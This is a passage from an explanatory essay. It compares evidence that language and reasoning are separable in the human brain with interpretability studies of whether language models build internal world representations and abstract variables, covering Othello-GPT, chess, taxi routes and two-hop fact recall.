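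Imaging shows which brain areas are active during a task, but not which ones the task requires. In one study that Fedorenko and colleagues cite, pictures of events activated the language network, though less than sentences about the same events did. Yet people with damage to that network did as well as healthy participants on a nonverbal task about the meaning of events, so the task didn't depend on that activity. Probes of language models are limited in the same way, because they can show that a model's activations contain some information but not that the model uses it.

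Strokes and other brain injuries can cause aphasia, a loss of language that in severe cases affects both vocabulary and grammar. Some people with severe aphasia can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, draw logical conclusions and find their way around. Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported in 2005 that patients with severe grammatical difficulties did as well as healthy participants on a range of numerical tasks. In another study, a patient with severely impaired grammar could work out what one person believes about another person's beliefs. The New York Times (2024) describes a test in which people with aphasia see that 123 becomes 321 and recognise that 456 should become 654.

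Other patients lose some of their ability to reason along with their language. Fedorenko and colleagues attribute this to the brain areas being close together, so that one injury can damage several. A few clear cases are enough for their argument, because one person who reasons well without language shows that language isn't necessary for that kind of reasoning.

Conversely, the ability to understand and produce sentences doesn't guarantee an ability to reason. People with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome often have intellectual disabilities but close to typical language, and some brain injuries impair problem-solving while sparing language.

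Adults with aphasia had language for decades before their injury, and it may have helped to build the abilities that survived. However, Fedorenko and colleagues note that deaf children who grow up with little or no exposure to speech or sign language can still learn mathematics and work out chains of causes, although some aspects of their reasoning develop late. Infants and many animals also solve problems without language. But teaching children a word for a relation, such as "same", can help them solve problems that involve it. Bengio similarly suggested that language may help people form sharper concepts.

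The conclusion remains disputed. The linguist Noam Chomsky has rejected the view that language is mainly for communication. Jeffrey Watumull argues in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, that language creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with oneself. The evidence from patients is strong evidence against the claim that all reasoning requires language, but it doesn't rule out that language makes some reasoning easier, or that some untested kind of thinking depends on it. Fedorenko and colleagues limit their claim to the kinds of thinking that researchers have tested.

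### Formal and functional competence in language models

If language and reasoning are separate abilities in people, it makes sense to assess them separately in models. Mahowald and colleagues (2024) distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, from functional linguistic competence, which is the ability to use language to understand and act in the world. For example, "A spider have eight legs" contains a formal error, while "A spider has six legs" is grammatical but false, which is a functional error.

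AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, used this distinction to study why language models resemble the human language network. The resemblance is a statistical one. Researchers give a model the same sentences that people read or heard while a machine recorded their brain activity. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's internal activity, and test it on new material. Recordings are noisy and brains differ, so even other people's brain data cannot predict a person's activity perfectly. AlKhamissi and colleagues adjust for this:

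normalised match = correlation for the model / consistency between people

For example, if a model's predictions had a correlation of 0.2 with the recordings and the consistency between people were 0.4, the normalised match would be 0.5.

AlKhamissi and colleagues examined eight models from the Pythia family, which have between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters and were trained only to predict the next token. Pythia's developers saved copies of each model throughout training, so the researchers could test it at 34 points over about 300 billion tokens. They compared the models with five sets of brain recordings. For each model, they used only the 128 units that responded most selectively to language, which they found with the same kind of comparison neuroscientists use to locate the brain's language network.

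The match was already about half its eventual level before training. In further tests with untrained networks, it was highest in designs that combined information from several words and took account of their order. Some of the resemblance therefore comes from how a transformer mixes information across positions rather than from learning.

The match to the brain barely changed over the first 128 million tokens of training. It then rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens, and levelled off or declined over the more than 290 billion tokens that followed. Scores on two sets of grammar tests followed a similar course and levelled off at around 4 billion tokens. Scores on six tests of functional competence, which covered world knowledge and physical, social and commonsense reasoning, rose later and kept rising. Grammar scores predicted the match significantly better than the functional scores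 did.

AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that formal competence drives the match. That is plausible, but their main evidence is that two curves rise and flatten at similar times, and anything else models learn early in training would produce the same pattern. The grammar tests are also imperfect, since untrained models, which have learned no English, scored above chance on them.

An experiment that changes the match directly is more informative. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) compares versions of a Llama model that differ in how well they match brain recordings of people reading a Harry Potter story. The version with a reduced match did worse on linguistic tests. A version with an improved match did significantly better on syntax and semantics, but its advantage on reasoning was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that the match mainly concerns language itself,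 although training that changes the match may also change other things.

Language models become more like people early in training, but this stops even as their predictions keep improving. Up to about 2 billion tokens, the Pythia models that predicted text better also matched brain activity better, but the relationship then weakened. AlKhamissi and colleagues found a similar change when they compared the models' errors with the reading times of 180 people, who tend to slow down at words that are hard to process. They suggest that the models become better than people at guessing the next word and start using regularities that people don't use.

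Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more brain-like. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that size did not reliably predict similarity to the brain once they used the same number of units from every model, which keeps large models from fitting better just because they have more units. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites studies on both sides. Raugel, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path as the human brain*, also looked at timing, comparing 17 models with the brain signals of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. Their title suggests a larger role for scale than AlKhamissi and colleagues found, but the order of processing steps is a different measure from the overall match.

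These comparisons can't establish whether a model reasons. The language network doesn't do arithmetic or logic in people, so a close resemblance to it would not show that a model does them. A model that resembles it poorly could still reason, using parts that correspond to other brain networks or to none. Some of the same researchers have looked for such parts, and EPFL's *New preprint* (2025) reports that 18 models contain units that mirror the theory of mind and multiple demand networks, as well as the language network.

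Functional scores kept rising while models were learning only to predict text. Next-token prediction can evidently improve a model's performance on questions about the world long after the model has learned most of its grammar. But a model can answer some of these questions by association, so higher scores don't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning.

### Why the medium of learning does not settle the question

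A language model may be able to reason even though the evidence on aphasia indicates that thought is not language. The model learns from language but can compute in some other form, because nothing in the arithmetic restricts the vectors between its input and output to representing words and grammar. The transformers in the grid-walker study, for instance, were given only lists of moves but computed the walker's position.

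The human evidence shows how people can learn facts through language and reason about them by other means. Someone can read that a spider has eight legs and an ant has six, then work out how many legs three spiders and two ants have in total. The facts came through language, but if Fedorenko and colleagues are right, the arithmetic happens outside the language network. They describe language as a critical source of information about the world, which is one reason growing up without it does so much harm.

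The evidence does undermine treating fluency as a sign of intelligence. People can use language well and reason poorly, so a model might too. This limits what anyone can infer from a well-written answer, but not what a model could learn from text.

The fact that text records human thought doesn't show that a model trained on it must reason, either. A multiplication table records the results of calculation, and a student who memorises it can say what 7 × 8 is but may not know how to work out 17 × 23. Text that shows the working is more helpful, but a model could still learn what working usually looks like without learning to do it reliably. For example, the models that Bachmann and Nagarajan trained on correct solutions to their path puzzle never learned how to find a solution.

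Levine's idea that models copy the function of the human mind does not solve this problem, because many different processes could have produced the same words. A general procedure has an advantage over memorised answers when there are too many possible problems to store, as in multiplication, but a model could learn a procedure that works and still differs from the one people use.

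## Experiments on small models trained on games and artificial sequences

Nobody can list all the hidden causes of a newspaper article, so researchers train small transformers from scratch on games, maps and random processes whose rules they know exactly. They can calculate the true hidden state after every token, such as the position on the board after each move in a game, and check whether the model represents it. If they alter the representation, they can also calculate how the model's predictions should change. Because they control the training data, they can test whether the model has merely memorised it.

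### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can therefore change squares some distance away, and working out who holds a square may require the whole history of the game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each token stood for one of the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc. The model was not given the rules, a picture of the board or information about which squares are neighbours. On games outside its training data, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training.

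Othello has four possible first moves. To test for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy of the model without the games that began with one particular move of the four, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent. Different openings can lead to the same position, but the model was trained only on lists of moves.

The researchers then trained probes to read from the model's vectors whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20 percent of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27 percent on an untrained model. Probes with an extra layer got as few as 1.7 percent wrong on the trained model but about 25 percent on an untrained one, so most of the reconstruction of the board must have happened inside the trained model rather than in the probe.

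To test whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues edited the board. They gave the model part of a game and chose one square, such as E6, which held a white disc. They calculated how to change the vector at the last move so that the probe's output for that square would switch from white to black, and made the change before running the next layer. Later layers partly undid the edit because they still received information from the unedited vectors at earlier moves, so the researchers repeated it at each remaining layer. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed.

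Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a much simpler description of the same representation. Their linear probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours") with 99.6 percent accuracy, while linear probes for black and white reached only about 75 percent. Because the players alternate, a direction that represents "mine" corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear probe for black cannot fit both cases.

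To make an edit with these directions, the researchers only had to add a multiple of the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square to the model's vector at every layer.

| Edit to the represented board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change one disc's colour, board reachable in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change one disc's colour, board unreachable in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
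| Change one disc's colour by addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase one disc by addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The strongest evidence comes from boards that cannot occur in legal play. No game in the training data contains such a position, so the model could not have memorised replies to it, yet its predictions followed the edited board almost perfectly. The model's representation of the board is an internal abstraction in the sense used here, because different sequences of moves can produce the same board and later layers use it to predict moves. However, the experiments only show that the model uses it to predict legal moves.

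The result holds across several model designs. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. Their method, which didn't rely on labelled examples, reached up to 99 percent accuracy. Transformers can also form abstract representations without being trained on next-token prediction. Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, trained small transformers to fill in hidden parts of simple visual scenes. Different visual tokens from the same object developed similar representations partway through the computation, and changing these representations changed the output.

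### A chess model that estimates the players' skill

Random Othello games involve no strategy, and the evidence from human games was weaker. When Li and colleagues trained a model on about 110,000 championship games, even their better probes got at least 9.4 percent of squares wrong. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that this model had too little data. He trained two transformers on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, written in standard notation, with each character as a token. The larger one, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. In a random sample of 100 games it played, each differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

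Linear probes on this model identified the contents of a square with 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 74.7 percent on an untrained model. To test whether the model used its internal board to choose moves, Karvonen deleted a piece it was about to move, such as a pawn on C2, from that board and left the written game unchanged. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on the board with that piece missing from 40.5 to 92 percent. Without the edit, the illegal moves were usually attempts to move the missing piece. The edit was less precise than those in Othello-GPT, because removing one pawn also made the model's representation of other pawns' positions less distinct.

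Player skill is another hidden cause of the moves in human games. The model never saw the chess players' Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results. A probe could still distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent on an untrained model. Estimating skill should help a model predict moves, because weak and strong players choose different moves in the same position.

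Karvonen found a direction that separated strong players' games from weak players' games and added it to the model's vectors. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the model's win rate against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. From the normal starting position, adding the direction raised the win rate only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent, while subtracting it lowered the rate to 11.9 percent. One explanation he offers is that random openings look like weak play, so the model, which was trained to predict players' next moves, continues with weak moves even though it could play better.

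### The predicted shape of beliefs

The moves of a chess game determine the position, but a predictor often can't be certain of the state behind a sequence. In the earlier example of a source that switches between two hidden states, the ideal predictor keeps a running probability for each state. To test whether transformers represent such probabilities, Shai and colleagues used a source that has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. A belief about this source consists of three probabilities, one for each state, that add up to 1, so one can plot it as a point in a triangle. The beliefs an ideal predictor would reach after every possible sequence form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

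The researchers trained a transformer to predict the tokens and recorded its final vectors, each with 64 entries. They used linear regression to find the formula that best converted a vector into the three probabilities. The plotted results formed the fractal. A flexible enough formula might produce a desired picture from almost anything, so they ran several checks. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a formula fitted to 20 percent of the data also worked on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each vector was paired with the wrong one, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

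Another source emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An ideal predictor of this source moves among 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. A model that represented only its next prediction could represent those states identically. Shai and colleagues measured how far apart the model's representations of different beliefs were. These distances closely matched the distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The full set of beliefs could be read only from all the layers together, which makes sense because the final layer needs to supply only the next prediction. Like any probe, however, the regression used to read the beliefs shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

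*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* identifies a mechanism that could produce such a representation, here of the walker's position and the elapsed time. The transformer's first attention component weights all the moves so far roughly equally and averages the vectors they contribute. Left and right contribute opposite vectors, as do up and down. After right, right and up, the average move is therefore (2/3, 1/3), which is the position (2, 1) divided by the number of steps. The order of the moves doesn't affect the average, and a separate component of the vector records the time.

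The researchers compared models trained on three kinds of walker: those with one destination, those with two possible destinations and those that had to avoid obstacles. Just after attention, the well-trained models represented position and time in almost the same way, with similarity scores of 0.95 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. Later layers turned this representation into probabilities for the next move, which differ between the three kinds of walker, and the models' representations became much less alike. So the statistics that predict the whole future shape the earlier representation, and those that predict only the next step shape the later ones.

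The obstacles also created three squares that had the same probabilities for the next move but not for later moves. The model represented these squares differently even though it didn't need to distinguish them to predict the next move. The researchers attribute this extra detail to the architecture, because attention needs little computation to work out a position. They did not test the models on data unlike their training data, so they can't say how far the averaging method would generalise.

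### Many local rules instead of one general rule

Othello-GPT's board representation is accurate, but researchers who later traced individual neurons found signs that the model computes it with a large collection of narrow rules. A person would learn one rule for trapping discs and apply it in every direction from every square. In the model, one neuron responds when a player has just taken A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to that player. This rule doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, and it is sometimes wrong, in which case later layers correct the result.

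The second half of the computation, from board to legal moves, looks similar. Individual neurons in just three of the model's layers detected about three quarters of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal, almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps predict legal moves because edge squares are more often legal late in the game. The researchers could not rule out that the model also contains a more compact procedure, but their best guess was that it uses a collection of independent rules.

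Nanda and colleagues had already found a hint of this. From about the middle of the game, the model often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the board was complete. When few squares are empty, simple cues may be enough to identify the legal moves. Yet editing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The model therefore seems to have more than one way of identifying legal moves.

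The architecture may be partly responsible for the narrow rules. A person follows a game by updating the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer doing the same would need about 60 layers for a full game. Othello-GPT has eight, so it has to compute the effects of many moves in parallel.

A model can encode a state correctly and still lack general rules. Twenty million random games include most local arrangements many times, so a thousand narrow rules that cover those arrangements can give the same predictions as one general rule. The training loss depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't favour the general rule. The difference would matter on a larger board, where a person who understood how trapping works could play immediately, but a model with separate rules for each part of the old board would have none for the new squares.

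### A taxi model with a map it cannot always follow

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that checking whether a model's next moves are legal is a poor test of whether it has learned the rules behind its data. They imagine a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions without storing anything about the board.

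They therefore proposed tests that look further ahead. If W is the true system, a model recovers it when, for every state q and every sequence s that leads to q:

continuations the model allows after s = continuations W allows from q

Since a model gives every token some probability, a token counts as allowed only if its probability exceeds a small threshold. A model satisfies this definition exactly if it always allows every legal next token and no illegal ones. But a model can be nearly perfect at predicting legal next tokens and still be far from satisfying the definition. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal after only one of them.

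Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". The models chose legal turns nearly 100 percent of the time, and probes could read the taxi's location from their vectors, but the models did poorly on the new tests. The street maps that the researchers reconstructed from each model's routes included streets with impossible orientations and others that passed over existing streets. Forcing the taxi to take detours also made the models much less reliable. The researchers found similar weaknesses in models trained on Othello and logic puzzles.

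Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) replied to this work in *World Modeling in Transformers*, which examined the inside of the taxi model trained on random routes. They found a separate direction in its activations for nearly every intersection and could read the correct one with high accuracy. To test whether the model also represented the streets, they inserted the direction for an intersection, gave the model a turn, and measured which other intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 percent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 percent. The model also had a "goal compass", a representation of the direction to the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

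Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to interference. The model stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its vector space, so their directions overlap. When the taxi has driven a long way and is still far from its destination, which rarely happens in the training data, the signal for its actual location weakens and the noise grows. A wrong intersection can then become more active than the right one, and the model makes a turn that is legal only at the wrong one. In the four main kinds of failure, removing the noise cut the probability the model gave to illegal turns by 63 to 90 percent.

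The model had the correct shared location for both routes in all 146 pairs examined from the compression test, including the 94 pairs that failed it. A model can therefore fail this test by getting lost later, on a difficult continuation, rather than by treating the same place as two different places.

Some confusion between intersections is harmless. The model tends to represent intersections that have the same legal turns with similar directions in its internal representations, so a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one too. Next-token training plausibly encourages this arrangement, because mixing up two such intersections does not worsen the prediction of the next turn.

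This evidence makes it hard to argue that the model has no coherent map, but Vafa and colleagues were right that the model is unreliable. They define recovery of the map by what a model outputs, and by that definition this model still fails. Beckmann and colleagues examined only the model trained on random routes in this detail, and the tests of its streets were imperfect. Their results suggest that faulty outputs, like correct ones, are weak evidence of what a model represents.

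### Orbits without forces

In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa and others, 2025), the hidden structure was a law of physics. The researchers trained a transformer on the paths of planets, and it accurately predicted orbits even in solar systems it had not seen. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits by describing their shapes, decades before Isaac Newton explained them with a force that depends on the masses of two bodies and the distance between them. The researchers wanted to know whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's explanation.

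Their method, the inductive bias probe, examines how a model extrapolates from a small amount of information about a new task. If the orbit model had organised its knowledge around Newtonian mechanics, learning to predict the forces on planets should have led it towards Newton's law. But when the researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe the forces the model predicted, they got a nonsensical law. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, forces did not emerge in the model's internal representations even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and the reason remained unclear.

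One plausible reason is that the task doesn't require calculating forces. A model can extend a planet's path accurately by estimating the shape of the orbit and the planet's progress along it. Newton's law becomes useful when the same principle must also explain falling apples or tides, which this model never had to predict. The result is good evidence that a model can predict accurately in one domain without learning the most general explanation of it, but weaker evidence about models trained on many domains at once.

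### Whether models infer facts that follow from a rule

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested more directly whether models learn general rules. They created artificial worlds with 1,024 numbered states and a few actions that move between them. In one world, the actions "left" and "right" undo each other, but the connections are otherwise random. If going left from state 2 leads to state 1, then going right from state 1 leads back to state 2. The researchers withheld 5 percent of the transitions from training. Each could be deduced from this rule and the remaining transitions.

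Researchers trained models in two ways on short paths of states linked by actions. In next-state training, the model saw every intermediate state, so it could predict each step separately. In compositional training, it saw the same paths without the intermediate states and had to predict where two actions in a row would lead. With next-state training, transformers learned every transition in the training data but correctly predicted less than 1 percent of those missing from it, and larger models and longer training didn't help. With compositional training, accuracy on missing transitions averaged 96 percent across several kinds of rule and model design. It still failed on rules under which repeating an action three, four or five times returns to the starting point.

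The difference resembles what happened in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path puzzle, where supplying the correct earlier steps let models avoid learning to plan. A model that can see the intermediate state can treat each transition as an isolated fact, but when the state is hidden, the model has to combine those facts internally, and a rule relating them becomes useful. Written steps may therefore make an answer easier to learn while reducing the need to learn how the steps fit together.

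Long chains of inference remained difficult. Some missing transitions could be inferred directly from the training data, while others required the model to infer one or more other missing transitions first. After compositional training on pairs of actions, accuracy fell from 95 percent for transitions that needed one round of inference to 49 percent for two rounds, 15 percent for three and 5 percent for four. Training on four actions in a row raised accuracy on two-round transitions to 95 percent.

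Detkov and Thomson also fine-tuned pretrained language models on facts about renamed people. Some models saw sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and others saw "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". On missing facts about grandparents, models trained on the first kind of sentence reached about 1 percent accuracy, and those trained on the second reached 73 percent. But the second kind nearly states the answer. In an artificial world, removing such hints reduced accuracy from 92 to 50 percent, compared with zero for next-state training. Neither kind of sentence taught the models that if Ines is Dana's parent, Dana is Ines's child. Ordinary text contains both kinds of sentences, so these results don't show how well pretraining teaches such rules.

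### Why the results do not transfer directly to language

Natural language has no single known hidden state. The theory that Shai and colleagues use can in principle describe very complicated sources, but it doesn't identify the hidden states behind a novel or a news report. There are many ways to divide the influences on a writer's next word into states, so researchers have to decide what to look for, and their first choice may be wrong. Even in Othello, researchers who looked for the obvious categories of black and white missed a simpler representation.

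Ordinary text also usually has no complete list of correct continuations. If researchers edit a model's representation of an Othello board, the rules of the game determine exactly which moves should become legal, but no comparable rule specifies how a story should continue after they edit the representation of a character's motives. Questions with definite answers, such as the one about the spider's legs, are easier to test.

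The training data differ too. Every token in Othello-GPT's training data concerned the same small board, whereas a language model may encounter any particular system only occasionally. The language model might then rely on shortcuts where a specialised model would learn to track the system's state. But the variety of text could also favour general rules, since a model that reuses one rule across many subjects has less to learn. Experiments with a single artificial world can't determine which effect is stronger.

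## Abstract variables and intermediate steps inside large language models

Researchers often study large language models directly by giving them puzzles with definite answers that don't depend on what the words mean. In one puzzle, the model is given "iac ilege iac", then "ptest yi ptest", then "ks ixe", and has to supply the next token. The answer is "ks", because the third token of each complete example repeats the first. Associations between words can't help, since the researchers pick the tokens at random from the model's vocabulary. The model needs to represent something like "the first item", whatever that item is.

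In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle to 13 open models from four families. The rule was either ABA, as above, or ABB, where the third token repeats the second. Llama 3.1 70B, the model they examined most closely, solved 95 percent of the puzzles after two examples.

### From tokens to variables and back

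A layer's attention component consists of many heads, which run in parallel and each have their own queries, keys and values. Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of heads solve the puzzle in sequence:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, act at the third token of each example. Their queries mainly carry the token's identity, so the second "iac" attends to the first. Their values mainly carry a token's position within the example. What the head adds to the vector is therefore something like "same as the first item", with little trace of "iac" itself.
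- Symbolic induction heads, in intermediate layers, act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third token of each finished example, where the earlier heads have left this variable, and predict that the same variable comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, use the predicted variable as a pointer. They attend to the first item of the unfinished example and copy its token, "ks".

To check that the first two kinds of heads carry a variable and not a token, the researchers used pairs of prompts that have the same answer for different reasons. One prompt follows ABA and ends in "ks ixe", so its answer is "ks". The other follows ABB and ends in "ixe ks", so its answer is also "ks". The researchers then copied activity from the second run into the first. If that activity carried the token "ks", the answer should stay the same. If it carried the variable "second item", the answer should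 change to "ixe". With s for the score the model gives a token, they measured:

effect = [s(ixe) − s(ks)] with patching − [s(ixe) − s(ks)] without patching

The test for the retrieval heads reversed the design. Both prompts followed the ABA pattern, but one ended in "ks ixe" and the other in "ixe ks", so only activity that encoded a specific token could change the answer.

The effects appeared at the predicted positions and layers. Activity carrying the variable mattered at the third token of each example in early layers, and at the end of the prompt in intermediate layers. Activity carrying the token mattered at the end of the prompt in later layers. As the researchers removed the heads with the largest effects, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Removing the heads with the smallest effects from the same layers did comparable damage only after they had removed almost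 every head.

The variable is an internal abstraction by the definition used here. A classifier that learned to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was more than 98 percent accurate on a completely different set. But the heads' outputs also retained some information about the particular tokens, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether the model manipulates symbols exactly or only approximately. They point out that people's logical reasoning also depends partly on what a problem is about.

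All the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models solved the puzzle almost perfectly with ten examples and had the three kinds of heads. The older GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. This suggests the mechanism accounts for the ability, although GPT-2 differs from the newer models in many other ways.

Such heads can also develop without training on language. According to *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), transformers trained from scratch on a version of the puzzle also developed symbol abstraction heads, but they used a different mechanism, a rotation, to apply the rule to the unfinished example. Large language models presumably acquired theirs without training on this puzzle. Tables, code and lists in a repeated format are plausible sources, because predicting the next entry often depends on its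 place in the format.

### Where in the model abstraction happens

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, looked for the layers that turn words into patterns. They wrote the same patterns in two vocabularies that shared no words, so that ABBA might appear as "cat dog dog cat" or "oil pig pig oil". They then trained probes to identify the pattern from what each layer added to the residual stream, using one vocabulary for training and the other for testing. The probes were most accurate in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study. In the same layers, the words themselves became harder to identify.

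Zhang and colleagues also used a statistical measure to rank attention heads by how much they combine information rather than mainly preserve it. The combining heads were most common in the middle layers. Removing them from Gemma 3 12B reduced its accuracy on mathematical word problems the most, removing random heads reduced it less, and removing the preserving heads reduced it the least. They report similar patterns in five models.

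This evidence is less specific than an answer that changes from "ks" to "ixe". The ranking was based on the models' responses to only ten word problems, and it reduced each head's activity to a single number at each step. The two studies' findings also differ somewhat on location, since Yang and colleagues found tokens becoming variables in the early layers of Llama. However, the studies used different models and methods, and "early" and "middle" are rough labels.

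Language models seem to use different neurons for different kinds of thinking. In six models, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the 0.1 percent of neurons that matter most for each of 46 tasks covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning. The neurons for these domains were largely separate, even within the same layer, and only the language neurons appeared in early layers. Removing a domain's neurons reduced accuracy in that domain by 25.9 percent on average, considerably more than in other domains.

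Without the language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes but could still largely reason, while without the physical reasoning neurons they wrote well-formed sentences that reached wrong conclusions. Fedorenko and colleagues describe a similar separation between language and reasoning in people with brain damage. These interventions on the models are better evidence that their abilities are separate than a statistical match with brain recordings.

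### Two-step recall in a commercial model

The model can solve the ABA puzzle from the prompt alone, but the spider question also requires facts it learned in training. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a question of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly answered "Austin".

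The researchers first trained a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs. It has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time, and many of them correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers then traced how the active features influenced one another and mapped these influences in an attribution graph. In this graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Alongside this two-step route, the model also used a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

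Because the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers tested the graph by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found with a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps with places that are not US states also worked, but the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly.

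These results are strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step for this question, but they don't establish how often models do so. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes.

Small models often fail to complete the second step. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports results for three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 questions that each join two facts. When asked about the facts separately, the models got nearly all of them right, but they correctly answered only 11 or 12 of the joined questions in their first wording. Their typical mistake was to give the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when the question asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. In these cases, the first step appears to have worked, but the model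 gave its result as the answer instead of using it in the second step.

### Combining facts that a model learned separately

A model that correctly answers a question about real people and places may have seen the answer stated directly. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", a fictional city. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born and required an immediate answer.

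The training data contained 693 such pairs of facts, each in many wordings. For 450 of the pairs, it also included the two-step question with its answer, to encourage the models to learn the general skill of combining facts. The researchers tested the models on the other 243. The models recalled the individual facts and could generally combine them when they wrote out the steps, but without those steps they did no better than chance.

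One possible reason is that the model stores Hay's birthplace in earlier layers than the fact that she is Russ's spouse. But if each fact were stored at a random depth, about half the pairs would be in the right order, so accuracy should have been around 50 percent. Balesni and colleagues still tested the idea by training only the first 12 or so layers on the first facts and only later layers on the second facts, and accuracy stayed at chance.

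They also added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity partway through the computation. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

The models could combine invented facts that had appeared together in one training document or in the prompt. A mathematical analysis of training, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024), similarly concludes that a model that learns to go from A to B and from B to C separately does not learn to go directly from A to C, but may if one training sequence contains both steps.

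Models could also combine two separately learned facts if one of them came from pretraining. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked what year that person's favourite language was released. Across 17 sets of invented facts and 63 kinds of question, the model answered about 20 percent correctly without writing out intermediate steps. Shortcuts can't explain this, because no text in the pretraining data could have linked the fictional people to the answers. The model answered questions about the real facts correctly only about 65 percent of the time, so it combined roughly a third of the pairs it could have.

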